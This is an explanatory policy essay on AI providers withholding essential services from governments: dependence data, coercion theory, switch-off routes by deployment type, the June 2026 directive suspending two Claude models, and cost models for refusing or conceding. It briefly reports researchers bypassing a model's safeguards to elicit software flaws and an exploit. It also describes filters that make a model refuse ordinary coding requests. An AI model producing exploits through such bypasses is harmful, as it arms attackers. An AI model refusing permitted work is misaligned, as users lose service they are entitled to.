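# AI providers withholding essential services to pressure governments

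## What it means to withhold an essential AI service from a state

Governments increasingly rely on artificial intelligence from a few private companies for public services, defence work and cyber security. Withholding means suspending, degrading, delaying or declining to renew such a service when a government relies on it. Coercive withholding means doing this, or threatening to, to make the government change a decision. How effective such a threat would be varies widely between governments and depends first of all on which companies supply which services.

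### The layers of supply

An AI service has four layers. The lowest is chips, mainly accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) identifies the US company Nvidia as the strategic supplier of both accelerators and their software. The next layer is cloud computing, which is rented processing and storage in another company's data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this business and are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their facilities.

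The models come next, and include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The application is the part a civil servant sees, such as a chatbot for public inquiries or Microsoft's Copilot writing up a meeting. Microsoft, the data-analysis company Palantir and small specialist vendors sell applications to governments.

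Several of these companies operate at more than one layer. Google, for example, rents out cloud capacity and also trains Gemini. A government can sign contracts for three different models and still depend on one cloud company or one chip supplier for all of them, as Marciniak points out.

### How far governments depend on them

Concentration is greatest among frontier systems, the most capable ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), drawing on an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Almost every other state reaches such models over the internet, through cloud services and programming interfaces, and keeps that access only as long as a foreign firm and a foreign government both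 allow it.

Reliance on American companies for ordinary cloud hosting varies much more between countries. *Technology dependence from scale economies* (Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi, 2026) examined 23,876 public-sector digital services in 158 countries and estimated the share in each country that runs on American cloud. The share was 81 per cent in Bahrain, 76 in Singapore, 51 in Britain, 49 in Japan, 26 in Italy, 3 in Argentina, 1 in South Korea, and zero in China and many poorer countries.

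The proposed explanation is based on size and wages. A cloud industry needs heavy research spending, which a small country cannot spread over enough customers. A poor country can get by with more labour and simpler tools, but high wages make that too expensive for a rich one. Small rich countries therefore have to rely on foreign providers, while large rich ones can choose whether to, and South Korea and Britain have made opposite choices. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The share of services also doesn't reflect how important each service is, so a library catalogue may count the same as a benefits system.

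*Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) cites an analysis by the trade publication Computer Weekly, which found that 95 per cent of Britain's central and local public bodies bought hyperscale cloud in 2023/24. Including software that runs on it, the figure was 99 per cent of more than 1,100 organisations. Hyperscalers or their resellers received £9.9bn of the £17.7bn that went to major technology suppliers. The 95 per cent figure is not necessarily worse than the 51 per cent figure, because the two measure different things, and the 95 per cent includes bodies with only one small subscription.

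Local councils can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that they should. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva et al., 2026) cites a Local Government Association report that 95 per cent of UK councils are using or exploring generative AI, a figure that includes councils only exploring it. The paper puts Microsoft's public-sector contracts since 2018 at over £1bn, nearly three times Palantir's. One of its seventeen interviewees called councils "at the mercy of vendors", but the complaint was about slow responses to feedback, not a cut-off. Others described staff using ChatGPT in secret, a form of dependence that doesn't show up in contracts.

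GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, grew from 80,000 users at its December launch to 1.5 million a day by June (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, while Harper (2026) put the number of heavy users at about half a million, in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. The portal relied on Gemini until ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), so the Pentagon now has alternatives if one supplier stops. ChatGPT's approval covers unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), so its popularity is poor evidence of what would fail in a war if it were withheld.

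Some governments are already buying alternatives. In April the European Commission awarded "sovereign cloud" contracts worth up to €180m over six years to four European-led groups, according to *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Reuters report. One participant, though, is S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French company Thales. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarises a similar finding by Stanford researchers, that buyers of "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI gain control over location and jurisdiction but the underlying technology stays American.

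### What makes a service essential

The daily harm from losing a service and the time needed to replace it are better guides to whether a government could do without it than user numbers and budgets, which are the easiest to collect. Replacement time is the number of days a government needs to restore an acceptable level of service without the provider. The total damage from a stoppage is roughly the daily harm added up over the replacement time, so it can be small if either is close to zero, even when the other is high.

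An AI service can be essential to a state even if few officials use it, because it may take a long time to replace. A model that screens benefit claims for forty officials is essential if fitting and testing a substitute takes four months. Losing a tool that writes meeting minutes for half a million officials would cause mostly annoyance, provided another tool was ready within the week.

There is little evidence on how long it takes to replace a provider. Hale (2026), in *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly*, reports what companies believe, but does not time actual switches or study governments. The belief is still plausible. Marciniak explains that a customer that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one provider has to redo all of that to move to another.

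Whether a service is essential can also depend on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because attackers use them too. But they accept that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which software flaws to patch, does not need frontier models, and that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A cyber agency might therefore be able to cope with losing its best model this year, but find the same loss dangerous in two years.

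### Five situations that look alike

When a service stops, the people who use it see the same error message whatever the cause. The right response depends on the cause.

| Situation | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment dispute | The provider wants its money | A cloud company closes a ministry's account after months of unpaid invoices |
| Use limit | The provider bars certain uses and supplies the rest | Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans |
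| Withdrawal from a market | The provider no longer wants the business | A developer leaves a country where new rules cost it more than it earns |
| Suspension on another state's orders | The provider is obeying a government elsewhere | Anthropic disabled two Claude models worldwide in June 2026 after Washington required licences for foreign users |
| Coercive withholding | The provider wants a change of policy | A cloud company warns a finance ministry that the tax system will go offline unless it drops a planned levy |

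The two Anthropic cases are real and the other three are invented. In practice the categories can be hard to tell apart, especially leaving a market and threatening to leave. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) suggests that AI firms could deter strict oversight in Singapore, where technology made up 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024, merely by threatening to relocate. A company that announces its departure a week before a vote may be leaving for financial reasons or trying to influence the vote. Singh and Reuel concede that it is often unclear whether firms undermine a state on purpose.

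Asking what would restore the service helps distinguish one kind of withdrawal from another. A payment dispute ends when the customer pays, whereas a company that has truly given up on a market will not return because a minister drops a proposed law. If another state ordered the withdrawal, appealing to the provider is mostly futile because it cannot lawfully resume service, so any bargaining is with that state. Woodward and Rogoyski expect such states to restore access selectively and to ask in return for concessions such as limits on technology cooperation with China.

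### When a refusal becomes a threat

Companies often refuse to sell things, and most refusals coerce nobody. Philosophers have debated what counts as coercion for half a century, mostly in response to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's conditions. P coerces Q when P wants to keep Q from doing something, P tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive, Q finds this credible, and Q holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence.

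A threat has the same form as an ordinary offer. "We will host your tax system only if you pay" and "we will host your tax system only if you drop the levy" are both conditional proposals. Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline, meaning how the recipient would fare without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than that baseline, and otherwise it is an offer.

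Nozick took the baseline to be "the normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer against the first baseline and a threat against the second. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. But preference cannot be the only test, since everybody would prefer free electricity, and a power company that cuts off customers who will not pay is doing ordinary business.

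In his 1987 book, which remains the standard starting point, Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which usually means violating their rights, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, illustrates the role of rights with two pharmacists, each demanding $50 from a patient who urgently needs medicine. The first runs a private business and charges a fair price. The second has a public salary and a duty to dispense the medicine free. Both patients face the same choice, but only the second can complain of coercion, because only that patient already had a right to the medicine.

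The finance ministry's case can be analyzed in the same way as the patient's. If its contract has three years to run and gives the cloud company no right to suspend service, the ministry is entitled to those three years, and "drop the levy or we stop" is a threat. But if the contract expires in June and nothing obliges the company to renew it, then on a strict reading of rights the company is only a seller naming an outrageous price. According to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar point against Nozick, arguing that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer.

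That conclusion is hard to accept for a state whose taxes stop coming in, and it can be challenged in two ways. The first is to appeal to what usually happens. If the company has renewed the contract four times in a row, the ministry had good reason to expect a fifth renewal. The second is to question the link between the act and the demand. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes theorists who object to proposals that tie a permissible act to an unrelated demand, as when someone threatens to report a crime unless the offender joins a clinical trial. Declining to renew a hosting contract in order to defeat a tax looks much like that. A use limit generally does not, because the demand is about what the provider's own product does.

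An assessor need not settle the dispute, because different baselines suit different questions. Wertheimer also thought so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*. The baseline for asking whether a court would help is what the state has a right to, but what the state was counting on is the better baseline for estimating the damage.

Unlike a pharmacist's customer, a state can legislate. A government that lacks a right to continued service can create one by statute or write it into the next contract, although it may be unable to enforce that right against a foreign provider. Wertheimer also requires that the victim of coercion have no reasonable alternative, so a government can protect itself by keeping one available. A ministry that can move its tax system elsewhere in ten days can refuse the company's demands, however wrongful the threat.

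Nozick's conditions for coercion are too narrow here in two ways. They require the threat to succeed, but a government also has reason to prepare for attempts that fail. They also require someone to make a threat, but a provider can get its way without one if a minister shelves a levy after guessing how the provider would react.

Anyone assessing a government's exposure therefore needs to determine whether a provider could extract concessions by suspending service or threatening to, and what would weaken the threat. The assessor first lists what each provider can switch off, how quickly, and on whose orders, then uses the list to estimate the provider's leverage. Older disputes in which firms held back investment, electricity or network access can test that estimate. A provider's refusal may also be a justified check on a government that is abusing its power, and the assessor has to weigh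 that before trying to remove the provider's ability to refuse. The assessor next considers law and contracts, which change what the state is entitled to, and then technical fallbacks, which shorten the time needed to replace the service.

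## Finding what a provider can switch off, and how fast

How quickly a provider can stop a service depends mostly on where the model runs and who controls access to it. An agency can use a model over the internet, keep a copy in a locked room with no outside connection, or do something in between. An assessor starts by finding out which arrangement each system uses.

### Six ways of running a model

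| Deployment | What the provider can do | How quickly | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface over the internet | Revoke credentials, block places or people, cut quotas, retire the version | Minutes to hours | Nothing that calls the model |
| Dedicated capacity in a commercial cloud | All of the above; the cloud company can also close the account | Minutes to hours | Systems and data held elsewhere |
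| Locally operated cloud running foreign software | Withhold updates and engineering help | Weeks to months | Everything at first, with growing security risk |
| Model on the customer's own machines | Let the licence lapse, withhold updates and support | At the next licence check, from days to a year | The installed model, until the check fails |
| Air-gapped installation | Decline to renew the licence, send updates or send staff | Months, or the licence's end date | The installed model, indefinitely if the licence has no end date |
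| Open-weight model, downloaded | Keep back the next model | No effect on the copy in use | The downloaded model, while the hardware lasts |

These times are estimates based on how each arrangement works, and a contract or a technical setting can change them.

An agency that uses a public interface sends every request to the provider's data centre with a credential, usually a long secret key that identifies the account. An administrator at the provider can revoke the key by marking it as invalid, without access to the agency's computers, and the agency's next request returns an error.

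The provider can also block by location, because each request comes from an internet address that roughly indicates a country. Users can evade such a block by routing their traffic through another country. Blocking by nationality is much harder, because an address doesn't show a user's citizenship. The provider would need to have checked each user's identity beforehand, or to rely on employers to report their workers' nationality.

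Quotas limit how many requests, or how much text, a customer can send in a given period. If the provider lowers an agency's quota, its chatbot may only seem slow, but its job that sorts the day's claims overnight may not finish by morning.

Providers also routinely retire old versions, usually with notice, because keeping them running costs money. The agency then has to repeat its tests on the replacement, whose answers may differ. To tell a hostile retirement from a routine one, the agency can check how much notice it got and whether other customers lost the version too.

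When an agency buys a model through a cloud company, dedicated capacity (processors reserved for one customer) protects it from congestion but not from withholding. The cloud company still controls the account and the model's developer can still withdraw the model, so either company can cut off the agency's access.

In a locally operated cloud, such as Google's French joint venture S3NS, a domestic company runs the data centre with software licensed from a foreign one. If the local staff really control administration, the foreign firm cannot simply close an account. It can withhold updates, but this has no effect on the first day. Once someone publishes a serious flaw in the software, however, the operator may be unable to repair it and have to choose between running an unsafe system and disconnecting it. That choice may now come sooner, because Woodward and Rogoyski observe that frontier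 models may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

Woodward and Rogoyski think small states can control inference, the running of a trained model, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. An agency gets most of that control by installing a model on its own machines, but the software may still include a licence check. Some programs contact the vendor's server at intervals, and others read a licence file with an end date. Either kind may not start without a valid licence, so a vendor can stop the service just by not renewing the licence.

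An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so no remote command can reach it. The vendor can influence it only through what people carry in, such as updates, new licence files and their own expertise. If the vendor withdraws its support staff, the model keeps working, but the next hardware fault or failed upgrade could stop it for weeks. Anthropic and the US government have disputed in court how far a supplier can influence a model already installed in Pentagon systems.

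An agency that runs its own downloaded copy of an open-weight model needs nobody's permission to keep using it. The developer can still keep its next model closed, as any provider can, and this matters most in work such as cyber defence. An agency that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company lacks this protection because it uses a public interface, although it can look for another host that offers the same model.

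### Slow degradation

Staff notice a shutdown within minutes. A provider could act less conspicuously by lowering quotas a little, sending some requests to a cheaper model, or tightening safety filters so that the model refuses more ordinary work. Providers also make each of these changes for innocent reasons.

The return of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in July 2026 is a useful example, though nothing suggests bad faith. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new safety filter would flag harmless coding requests more often than before, and an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer whatever the filter blocked. Subscribers on some plans could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance during the first week. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained days after the return that the model had got worse. They may have been noticing the filter, a real decline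 in the model, or ordinary variation in its answers. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever it blocked a request, but a provider that meant to harm a customer would probably not do so.

Small declines also take a lot of marking to detect. Suppose a model used to get 90 per cent of benefit letters right and an agency suspects that it now gets 85. The agency would need to mark about 680 answers from before the suspected change and 680 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a drop of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At five minutes each, that takes more than 110 hours. About 30 answers from each period would be enough to detect a fall to 60 per cent. An agency that kept no answers from before the change can't make the comparison.

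Even a clear decline doesn't prove intent. The agency's own documents may have changed, or the provider may have altered the model for everyone, and the provider holds most of the logs that could show the cause. The agency's best check is to ask another customer to run the same test, since degradation aimed at one government should not affect other customers.

Secrecy also limits what the provider can gain, because a threat works only if the government knows about it. A provider that secretly degrades service cannot openly ask for anything in return, but it could hint in a private meeting that service would improve once some other matter was settled. Officials should keep a written record of any such remark.

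### The June 2026 directive

The best-documented sudden loss of an AI service began with an order from the US government. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme.

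Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the government, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

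The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer the same day, even though the directive did not tell it to cut off Americans. One peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All of Anthropic's other models kept working.

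The shutdown followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. According to *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei declined. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit. In both accounts, the foreign customers who lost access to the models had no part in the dispute.

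Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, by its own count. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski add that government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. But the harm was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Most agencies had not had time to build anything important on it, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. Losing a model that an agency had relied on for two years would be much worse.

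Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list consisted of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, so allied governments were not among the first to regain access. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Customers who used it through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited slightly longer than those who bought directly from Anthropic.

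Allied governments tried to negotiate while the models were off. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That account rests on one unnamed person. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron led talks at the G7 summit on 17 June about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blaming "overreliance on certain models". Singapore's government was calmer, and its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told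 parliament on 7 July that frontier access was helpful for specific uses such as advanced research.

The allies got little in writing. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, mainly asked for guarantees of future access when he visited Washington around the end of June, and went home without them. Reiners still thinks the fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. He argues that the directive was a hasty response to a security report, and that the White House, if it wanted to coerce its allies, would have less self-destructive ways to do so than ordering the country's most profitable companies to stop selling. This is a plausible account of motive but is less reassuring about the risk, because a hasty order made for other reasons cuts off a foreign ministry as completely as a hostile one.

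The legal basis for another such directive is uncertain. The directive was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had consistently held that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill before Congress would have given it the power over remote access that it relied on in the letter. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide.

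S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. He added that AI companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share new models with it before release. A state that relies on American models should therefore assume that a similar order could come with as little notice as the last one. A court might eventually strike down such an order, but few lawsuits end within 19 days.

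### What the directive reveals about a company acting alone

The June case is good evidence of what a provider can do, but not of what it would choose to do, because a government gave the order. Anthropic switched off a model worldwide on the day it received the letter, including for customers on other companies' clouds. Two weeks later it began switching the model back on for a list of named organisations. A company that wanted to pressure one ministry would have an easier task, since it would only need to know which accounts belonged to the ministry.

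Anthropic did not want to stop the service. It objected publicly, apologised to customers and worked to restore access to the models. A company that cut off a ministry for its own purposes would be in a weaker legal position than Anthropic, because it could not argue that the law had forced it to stop. It might have to pay damages for breach of contract, and its own government might step in on the customer's side.

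On the available evidence, the directive was not coercive withholding against the allies either, because nobody told them to change a policy to get the models back. Anthropic was the one that made concessions, by building the new filter and promising the US government early access to future models, along with computing power for testing them. The case therefore looks more like a state pressuring a company than the reverse.

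### An inventory for one agency

The inventory below is for an invented European customs agency with 3,000 staff. Replacement times are estimates unless marked as tested.

| System | How it runs | Who can stop it | Work stops after | What still works | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo screening | Public interface to an American model | Model developer; US government | Hours | Older fixed rules, at a third of the volume | 60 days |
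| Writing assistant, 2,100 users | Dedicated capacity in an American cloud | Cloud company; model developer; US government | Hours | Staff write unaided | 5 days |
| Duty payments | Locally operated cloud, American software | Software owner; US government | 1 to 3 months, at the first serious flaw | Everything until then | 270 days |
| Smuggling intelligence | Air-gapped, licence ends 31 March | Vendor, by not renewing | 31 March | Everything until then, later searches by hand | 120 days |
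| Document translation | Open-weight model on the agency's servers | Nobody remotely | No fixed limit | Everything, until hardware fails | 10 days (tested) |
| Fraud alerts | Product of a small domestic vendor | Vendor; developer of the cargo-screening model; US government | Hours | Officers check the largest declarations | 90 days |

The fraud alerts took the longest to fill in. The purchasing records showed only a contract with a domestic company, so the agency had to ask that company which outside services its product used. The product sends every declaration to the American model that also screens cargo. One order from Washington would stop both systems on the same afternoon, and the agency had been counting on the same forty officers to do both jobs by hand.

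The intelligence system is safe from a sudden cut-off, but its licence will expire. Since a replacement would take 120 days, the agency needs either a signed renewal or a replacement project under way by 1 December. If the vendor delays renewal talks until January, the agency will be negotiating without enough time to replace the system before the licence expires.

Contracts and interviews won't reveal everything, particularly where staff use chatbots without permission. The agency also searched its network logs for connections to AI companies, then blocked those connections for an hour on a quiet Sunday morning. The phone line lorry drivers use to book inspections, which nobody had listed, stopped working.

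## Estimating how much leverage a threat would carry

Once a government knows which services a provider could stop, and for how long, it can estimate whether it would be better off refusing a threat or giving in. The estimate depends on how much damage a stoppage would cause, how much the government would lose in total by giving in, and how likely the provider would be to carry out the threat.

### When giving in is cheaper

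In the invented example of the finance ministry, a cloud company threatens to stop the tax system unless the ministry drops a levy. Suppose each day without the system would cost the ministry $20m in overtime, interest on what it borrows in the meantime, and tax it never recovers. That is far less than it collects in a day, because most taxpayers would pay eventually.

If replacement takes 90 days and nothing works until then, the total loss, L, is 90 × $20m, or $1,800m.

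A fallback (a substitute system prepared in advance) lowers L even if it restores only part of the lost value. Suppose a fallback restores 70 per cent of that value after five days. The ministry then loses $20m a day for five days and $6m a day for the remaining 85, so L falls to $610m. A better fallback might restore 90 per cent after one day, with full replacement on day 60. The ministry then loses $20m on the first day and $2m on each of the next 59, so L falls to $138m.

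The ministry has a financial reason to concede when

C < p × L

where p is the chance that the company carries out the threat if the ministry refuses, and C is the total cost of conceding. C includes the cost of inviting further threats. Suppose the levy would raise $120m, and officials see a two-in-three chance that giving in would bring another demand of the same size. That adds $80m, so C is $200m. If every concession carried the same risk of another demand, the sum would be $360m.

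| Fallback | L | p × L when p is 0.3 | Cheaper choice when C is $200m | Conceding is cheaper if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800m | $540m | Concede | 0.11 |
| 70% after 5 days | $610m | $183m | Refuse | 0.33 |
| 90% after 1 day, full replacement on day 60 | $138m | $41m | Refuse | No value of p |

With the weaker fallback, the ministry should refuse if the probability that the company will stop the service is 0.3 and concede if it is 0.35, but nobody can estimate that probability so precisely. With the stronger fallback, the ministry can refuse even if the company is certain to stop the service, so it no longer has to guess what the company intends.

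### When the provider would go through with it

The threat is credible only if carrying it out would cost the company less than backing down. Suppose the company expects $60m in profit from the three years left on the ministry's contract, and would owe $100m in damages and fines for breaking it. It also makes $900m a year from other governments. If 4 per cent of that business went elsewhere for three years, the company would lose another $108m, bringing the cost of a stoppage to $268m.

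Backing down would cost the company $100m for its own share of the levy, and perhaps another $100m if other countries copied the idea. The stoppage would cost $268m, which is more than the $200m it would lose by backing down, so the company is bluffing. But if only 1 per cent of the other business left, the stoppage would cost $187m and the threat would be credible.

The answer depends on how other customers would react, which the company itself may not know. If the ministry knew both totals, it could set p close to zero or one. A value of 0.3 mostly reflects the ministry's uncertainty about which total is larger, and partly the chance that executives miscalculate or act in anger.

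A provider can also profit from restraint if coercing one customer would drive others away. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that a dominant power can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then stay in its network. A cloud company has a similar reason to sign away its right to suspend service. If it refuses to sign even a narrow promise that would require it to give up little, the ministry has some reason to raise its estimate of p.

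### Changing the daily loss and the time to compel service

The daily loss is often as uncertain as p. If p is 0.3 and C is $200m, conceding becomes cheaper than refusing once the daily loss passes about $7m with no fallback, $22m with the weaker fallback and $97m with the stronger one. The daily loss also varies over the year. A tax system matters most in the week when returns are due, and a company that wanted to do harm could pick that week.

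A state may also be able to use emergency powers to order the provider to resume service. If the order works, the losses end early.

| Fallback | L if service resumes on day 10 | L if service resumes on day 30 | L with no order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | $600m | $1,800m |
| 70% after 5 days | $130m | $250m | $610m |
| 90% after 1 day | $38m | $78m | $138m |

With p at 0.3, refusing is cheaper than conceding even for a ministry with no fallback, provided it can compel service within 33 days. But this assumes that the provider obeys, which a foreign one may not. If an order to restore service on day 30 has an even chance of failing, the expected L for that ministry is $1,200m, and conceding becomes the cheaper option again.

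### Why substitutes matter more than market share

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how states turn trade into power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). According to *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Hirschman defined dependence as the part of a country's well-being that its trading partners could take away. L is an attempt to quantify this dependence.

Hirschman's main point was that the side that needs the trade less has power over the other. In the example, the ministry loses $20m a day while the company loses about $55,000 a day in profit on the contract, so the contract alone does little to restrain the company.

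Hirschman looked at a country's overall trade, whereas *The Logic of Strategic Assets* looks at who supplies particular goods. Around the start of the First World War, for instance, Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. A British blockade stopped the shipments, although Chile had not refused to sell. Anthropic's foreign customers were in a similar position in June 2026, when a third party stopped the company from supplying them even though it wanted to keep selling.

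*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), which turns Hirschman's idea into a model of world trade, finds that dependence comes from flows a country cannot replace, because losing an input damages production further down the chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy*, adds that a higher price for a scarce input often matters little because the input is a small part of the final cost, but losing it altogether can stop production. A ministry could probably absorb a doubled hosting bill but not the loss of hosting.

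Even a small alternative can weaken a dominant supplier considerably. The IMF's *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) argues that a supplier that provides 95 per cent of an input has far more power than one that provides 85 per cent, because customers have meaningful options only in the second case. SUERF's *Geoeconomic Pressure* estimates that a supplier can lose as much power when its share falls from 95 to 85 per cent as when it falls from 85 to 50. Both works are mainly about financial services and whole countries, so the figures may not apply to a single agency's AI systems.

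The reasoning probably carries over, since an agency with a small fallback would use it for its most important work. Suppose large employers account for a tenth of the ministry's tax processing but half of the daily loss. A fallback that handled only that tenth from day five would cut L from $1,800m to $950m. Assessors should measure a fallback by the share of the value it restores, which may be much greater than its share of the workload.

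### How a competitive purchase turns into dependence

A government can choose an AI provider from many bidders and still become dependent on it. Once the government has invested in systems that would be worth much less with any other provider, its current provider can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 towards the cost of the machine. The next-best customer at that site would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and push the price down almost to $3,500, gaining up to $2,000 a day, because the owner has no better offer.

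The press owner can also hold up the publisher, which is closer to the ministry's problem. A newspaper that cannot find another press by tonight loses much more than a day's rent. Klein and colleagues point out that a threat to withdraw the press is credible even if it is illegal and a court might forbid it, because even a short interruption is so costly. They observe that newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers usually do not. A book can wait for a press in another city, so its publisher has little to fear from any one printer.

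In his 2009 Nobel lecture, Oliver Williamson described how competition among many bidders can shrink to a relationship between a few parties during the contract and again at renewal. Some of the investments that cause this develop only with use, such as the skills that staff learn on the job. For example, a customs agency might choose its cargo-screening model from six good offers. Two years later, after it has tuned its risk rules to that model's scores and trained its officers to read them, switching to any of the other five might take months.

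A buyer can limit hold-up by designing the work to suit several suppliers, which usually reduces performance, or by keeping standby facilities that it would not otherwise need. The figures from the tax example help to estimate what a standby is worth. When a threat arrives, the ministry bears the smaller of C and p × L, which is $200m with no fallback, $183m with the weaker fallback and $41m with the stronger one.

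The weaker fallback thus changes the ministry's decision but saves only $17m. The stronger one saves about $159m, so if the ministry expects such a threat once in twenty years, that fallback is worth roughly $8m a year as protection against threats. Both may be worth more than these amounts, because a company that expects a refusal has less reason to make the threat, and because a fallback also helps during other outages, such as when a data centre floods.

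Klein and colleagues also stress that suppliers usually behave because they want future business. This restraint weakens when a company already plans to leave the country, or when the customer cannot realistically switch suppliers.

### Why compelling is harder than deterring

*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book on military strategy, distinguishes between deterring someone from acting and compelling them to act. "If you introduce a levy, we will stop hosting your tax system" is meant to deter. After making the threat, the company can wait, and it loses nothing as long as the ministry doesn't introduce the levy.

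"Drop the levy or we will stop" is harder to make work. The company has to set a deadline and say what would satisfy it, which could be anything from a year's delay to a permanent repeal. The ministry often won't believe the threat until the company stops service, and the company must then bear the losses until the ministry gives in. A ministry that can run on its fallback for months may outlast the company.

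For a threat to compel a ministry, the ministry must also believe that conceding will end it. If it suspects that the company would cut the service anyway, or return next year with a new demand, it has less reason to concede. The calculation can include this by subtracting from p the chance that the company cuts the service even after a concession. If that chance is 0.2, conceding reduces the expected loss of the ministry with no fallback by only 0.1 × $1,800m, or $180m. This is less than the $200m cost of conceding, so the ministry should refuse.

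Schelling nevertheless regarded cutting off supplies as one of the easier ways to compel someone. A landlord who turns off the water and electricity does little harm on the first day and leaves the tenant to decide when to go. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, so President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until those troops withdrew. The French depended entirely on these supplies, and the troops withdrew.

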